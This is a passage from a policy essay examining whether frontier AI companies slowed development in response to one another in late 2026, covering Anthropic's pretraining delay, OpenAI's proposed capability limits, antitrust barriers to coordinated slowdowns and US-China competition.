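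Gan's more specific criticism is that the Accord covers how carefully the companies work but not how fast they develop more capable systems. In Gan's three-lab model, a lab will not delay mainly because it is competing for the prize, and auditing its safeguards does not change that competition.

Better safeguards can even lead companies to push the technology further. In Fudenberg and Koh's contest for market share, if better safeguards halved the hazard at every level of technology, both firms would continue to level 5.2 instead of 3.5, and the total chance of disaster would rise from 78 to 83 per cent. The example is extreme, and its firms care only about profit, but it shows why safety rules and speed limits are not substitutes for each other.

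The Accord could still make a later speed limit easier to adopt. Auditors who already had access to a company's records could also check its pace of development, and the six signatories include most of the leading American developers. The companies would have to agree on what the auditors should measure and let them publish the results.

### The statements of 30 November

Anthropic went further at the end of November, when Amodei announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. WPXI reports that no particular incident prompted the postponement, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

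Anthropic used the delay partly to improve its own security and alignment, meaning how reliably its models act as people intend. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also presented the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of principles he wanted Congress to make law. The delay is therefore the closest any company in this record has come to slowing its training first in the hope that others would follow.

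Rivals could not verify the delay. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or would see training begin. The best evidence is in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed on 26 October, where the company stated that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month. This is more credible than an essay because a company can face legal penalties for false statements to investors. But it also means that Anthropic had chosen the delay at least a month before publicly presenting it as an example.

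The pause was also partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. It delayed the general release of some newer models until it could better detect misuse, but it had released two others on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

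Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but the delay's direct effect on safety is probably much smaller. In Gan's model, a six-week delay by one of three labs racing at full speed would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 74 per cent, so most of the benefit would have to come from the example it set.

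The financial cost is hard to judge. Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over about a decade and can't cancel roughly 80 per cent of it. Six weeks of that commitment would average about $6 billion, but a company that postpones training can use its chips to serve customers or study safety. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't prove investors liked the delay.

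Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Such a wait is a short version of Gan's model lag, which raised the risk if a foreign follower kept racing. A waiting period for American companies alone might therefore also need measures to keep the follower from catching up, such as the tighter controls on AI chip exports to China that Amodei wants.

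According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He wants a law because a single company that refused to comply could endanger everyone. The law would let regulators block training or deployment above certain capability levels unless safety had improved too, but he does not propose specific levels.

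OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. It called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise over time, and developers would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI said it wanted shared standards because it was making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

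OpenAI suggested measuring progress with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. It promised to publish its own scores. A common measure would help, since companies cannot agree to a limit that each calculates differently. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that scores from different labs are hard to compare, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The scores also don't reflect gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures.

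OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Its proposal describes what a joint commitment might contain, and so far it binds OpenAI only to publishing its scores.

### Did any company slow down because a rival had?

No public evidence shows that any company slowed its development because another had done so. To show that one had, we would need to know its schedule before its rival slowed down, see that schedule change afterward, and have reason to think it would not have changed anyway. Outsiders rarely know even the original schedule.

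OpenAI and Anthropic may each have found it easier to stop because the other had slowed down or was talking about doing so. OpenAI's September pause began within two weeks of Amodei's essay, but OpenAI also had an incident of its own to deal with. Anthropic's delay came after OpenAI's pauses, but Amodei attributed it to Anthropic's security and alignment work. The timing is consistent with mutual influence, but also with each company acting entirely for its own reasons.

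Other companies showed little sign of waiting. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But both companies may have trained their models months before releasing them, so these dates don't show how fast either was working in the autumn. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace compares one year with the next, so it can't show the effect of a delay that had just begun.

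There is better evidence that companies copy each other's safety practices. OpenAI and Google published policies similar to Anthropic's scaling policy, and OpenAI matched the evaluator pledge. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and says recruitment drives much of it. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and after a few such messages those companies usually become more interested in the practice.

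This mechanism could spread practices that make a company more attractive to work for. It is less likely to spread a slowdown, which may drive away researchers who want to work on the best models. Amodei acknowledges that a company in the lead does more to improve its rivals' practices but also speeds up the field. Thezvi thinks Anthropic's example therefore encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as to improve their practices, and that even the best current practices are far from adequate.

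### Does competition law allow an agreed slowdown?

If companies will not slow down separately, they might do so by agreement, but American competition law makes that risky. Felstead explained in June why a court might treat an agreed pause as an illegal limit on output. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that, after Amodei's essay, companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

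Officials were unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said that genuine safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now leads the division, offered a meeting to any lab with a concern.

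Both sides can be right because they are partly discussing different agreements. Woodward pointed to a 2014 government statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks. Mondaq notes that such guidance may not cover an agreement about the pace of development or timing of releases. Companies can probably share details of a dangerous flaw without much legal risk, but an agreement to train more slowly is a much harder case.

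Lawyers disagree about how a court would rule on an agreement between AI companies to slow down. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports several of their views. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made their position worse by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed common safety procedures and treated slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, so the law should protect such agreements.

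Another danger is that companies could treat a common safety standard as a maximum. In Europe, carmakers that had cooperated on cleaner exhaust technology agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. An agreed pause would have the opposite aim, but AI companies could still make the same mistake, so any agreement should leave each of them free to be more careful than the rest.

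Regulators can reduce the legal risk without a general exemption. The Justice Department can review a proposed arrangement in advance and say whether it intends to challenge it. Lawfare suggests that regulators issue guidance promising to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research instead of automatically condemning cooperation. Holland & Knight warns, however, that existing protections are only partial, and that companies would still have to consider private lawsuits and their duties to shareholders.

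Competition law does not explain why companies have not done more on their own. Any company can slow its own training, admit evaluators or publish its progress. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety. The law becomes a serious obstacle when a company is willing to slow down only if its rivals promise to do the same.

A statute would solve the problem by requiring all American developers to slow down. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin argues that the November 2026 elections made one more likely. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and he thinks an AI bill might get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill,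 at least 11 Republican senators and perhaps 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin thinks it is more realistic to pass popular measures separately or attach them to bills the government cannot do without.

### Do leading companies want protection from competitors?

Critics suspect safety is a pretext. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes regulation to serve its own interests. He later called the request for an antitrust exemption an excuse to build a cartel. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but observes that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and would require its rivals to adopt practices it already follows.

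The companies could gain from a slowdown. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) explains that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. A voluntary slowdown might also delay stricter laws and let companies earn back what they have spent on existing models. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, similarly argued that the largest labs can afford enough lawyers to write the rules and shut out everyone else.

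Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders meant what they said, a conclusion drawn from years of covering companies. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, argues that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the debate over AI is happening in the open and much of the public distrusts the industry. Amodei's proposed law would also apply only to frontier companies, so a small competitor would be exempt until it approached the frontier.

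The content of the rules matters more than the motives of the companies that support them. A company can sincerely fear a disaster and also profit from a law against it, just as chemical companies in Montreal Protocol countries benefited from a ban on imports from non-members. A waiting period for new frontier models would most burden whichever company had the best one, which could well be Anthropic, while expensive paperwork for every developer would most burden small companies. Legislators can therefore accept a waiting period, reject provisions that mainly protect incumbents, and let an independent agency set the thresholds.

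Suspicion still matters, because a rival that thinks Anthropic is trying to protect its lead will see an offer of mutual restraint as a competitive move and be less likely to join. Anthropic could reduce that suspicion by accepting limits that disadvantage it more than they disadvantage its rivals.

### Competition with China

The same problem is worse between countries. Trump rejected a slowdown in September because he feared losing ground to China, and Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

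China's objection has some basis. Amodei wants the two countries to coordinate on safety while the United States continues to restrict China's access to advanced chips. He compares a limit on the speed of self-improving AI to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles without removing either side's deterrent. But the superpowers had roughly similar arsenals when they agreed to those caps. If two countries accept the same speed limit when one is ahead, the other stays behind, and export controls could widen the gap. China would therefore probably want those controls relaxed.

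Whether the United States can accept a delay depends on how much of its lead over China it can safely lose. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if every American company delayed and no Chinese company did. Thezvi thinks the American lead is larger and that the United States has other ways to slow China down.

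Security work can change this calculation. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. If so, the US loses part of its lead whether or not its companies slow down. A delay that a company uses to protect its weights, as Anthropic says it is doing, may preserve more of that lead than it gives up, which would make the delay in the country's own interest even if its rival keeps racing.

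After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. Such a channel can keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit how fast either develops AI.

Amodei lists agreements the two countries might attempt, in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. The ban is a sensible place to start because each country would lose very little even if the other cheated. But like the treaty that still allowed underground nuclear tests, it would let the main competition continue.
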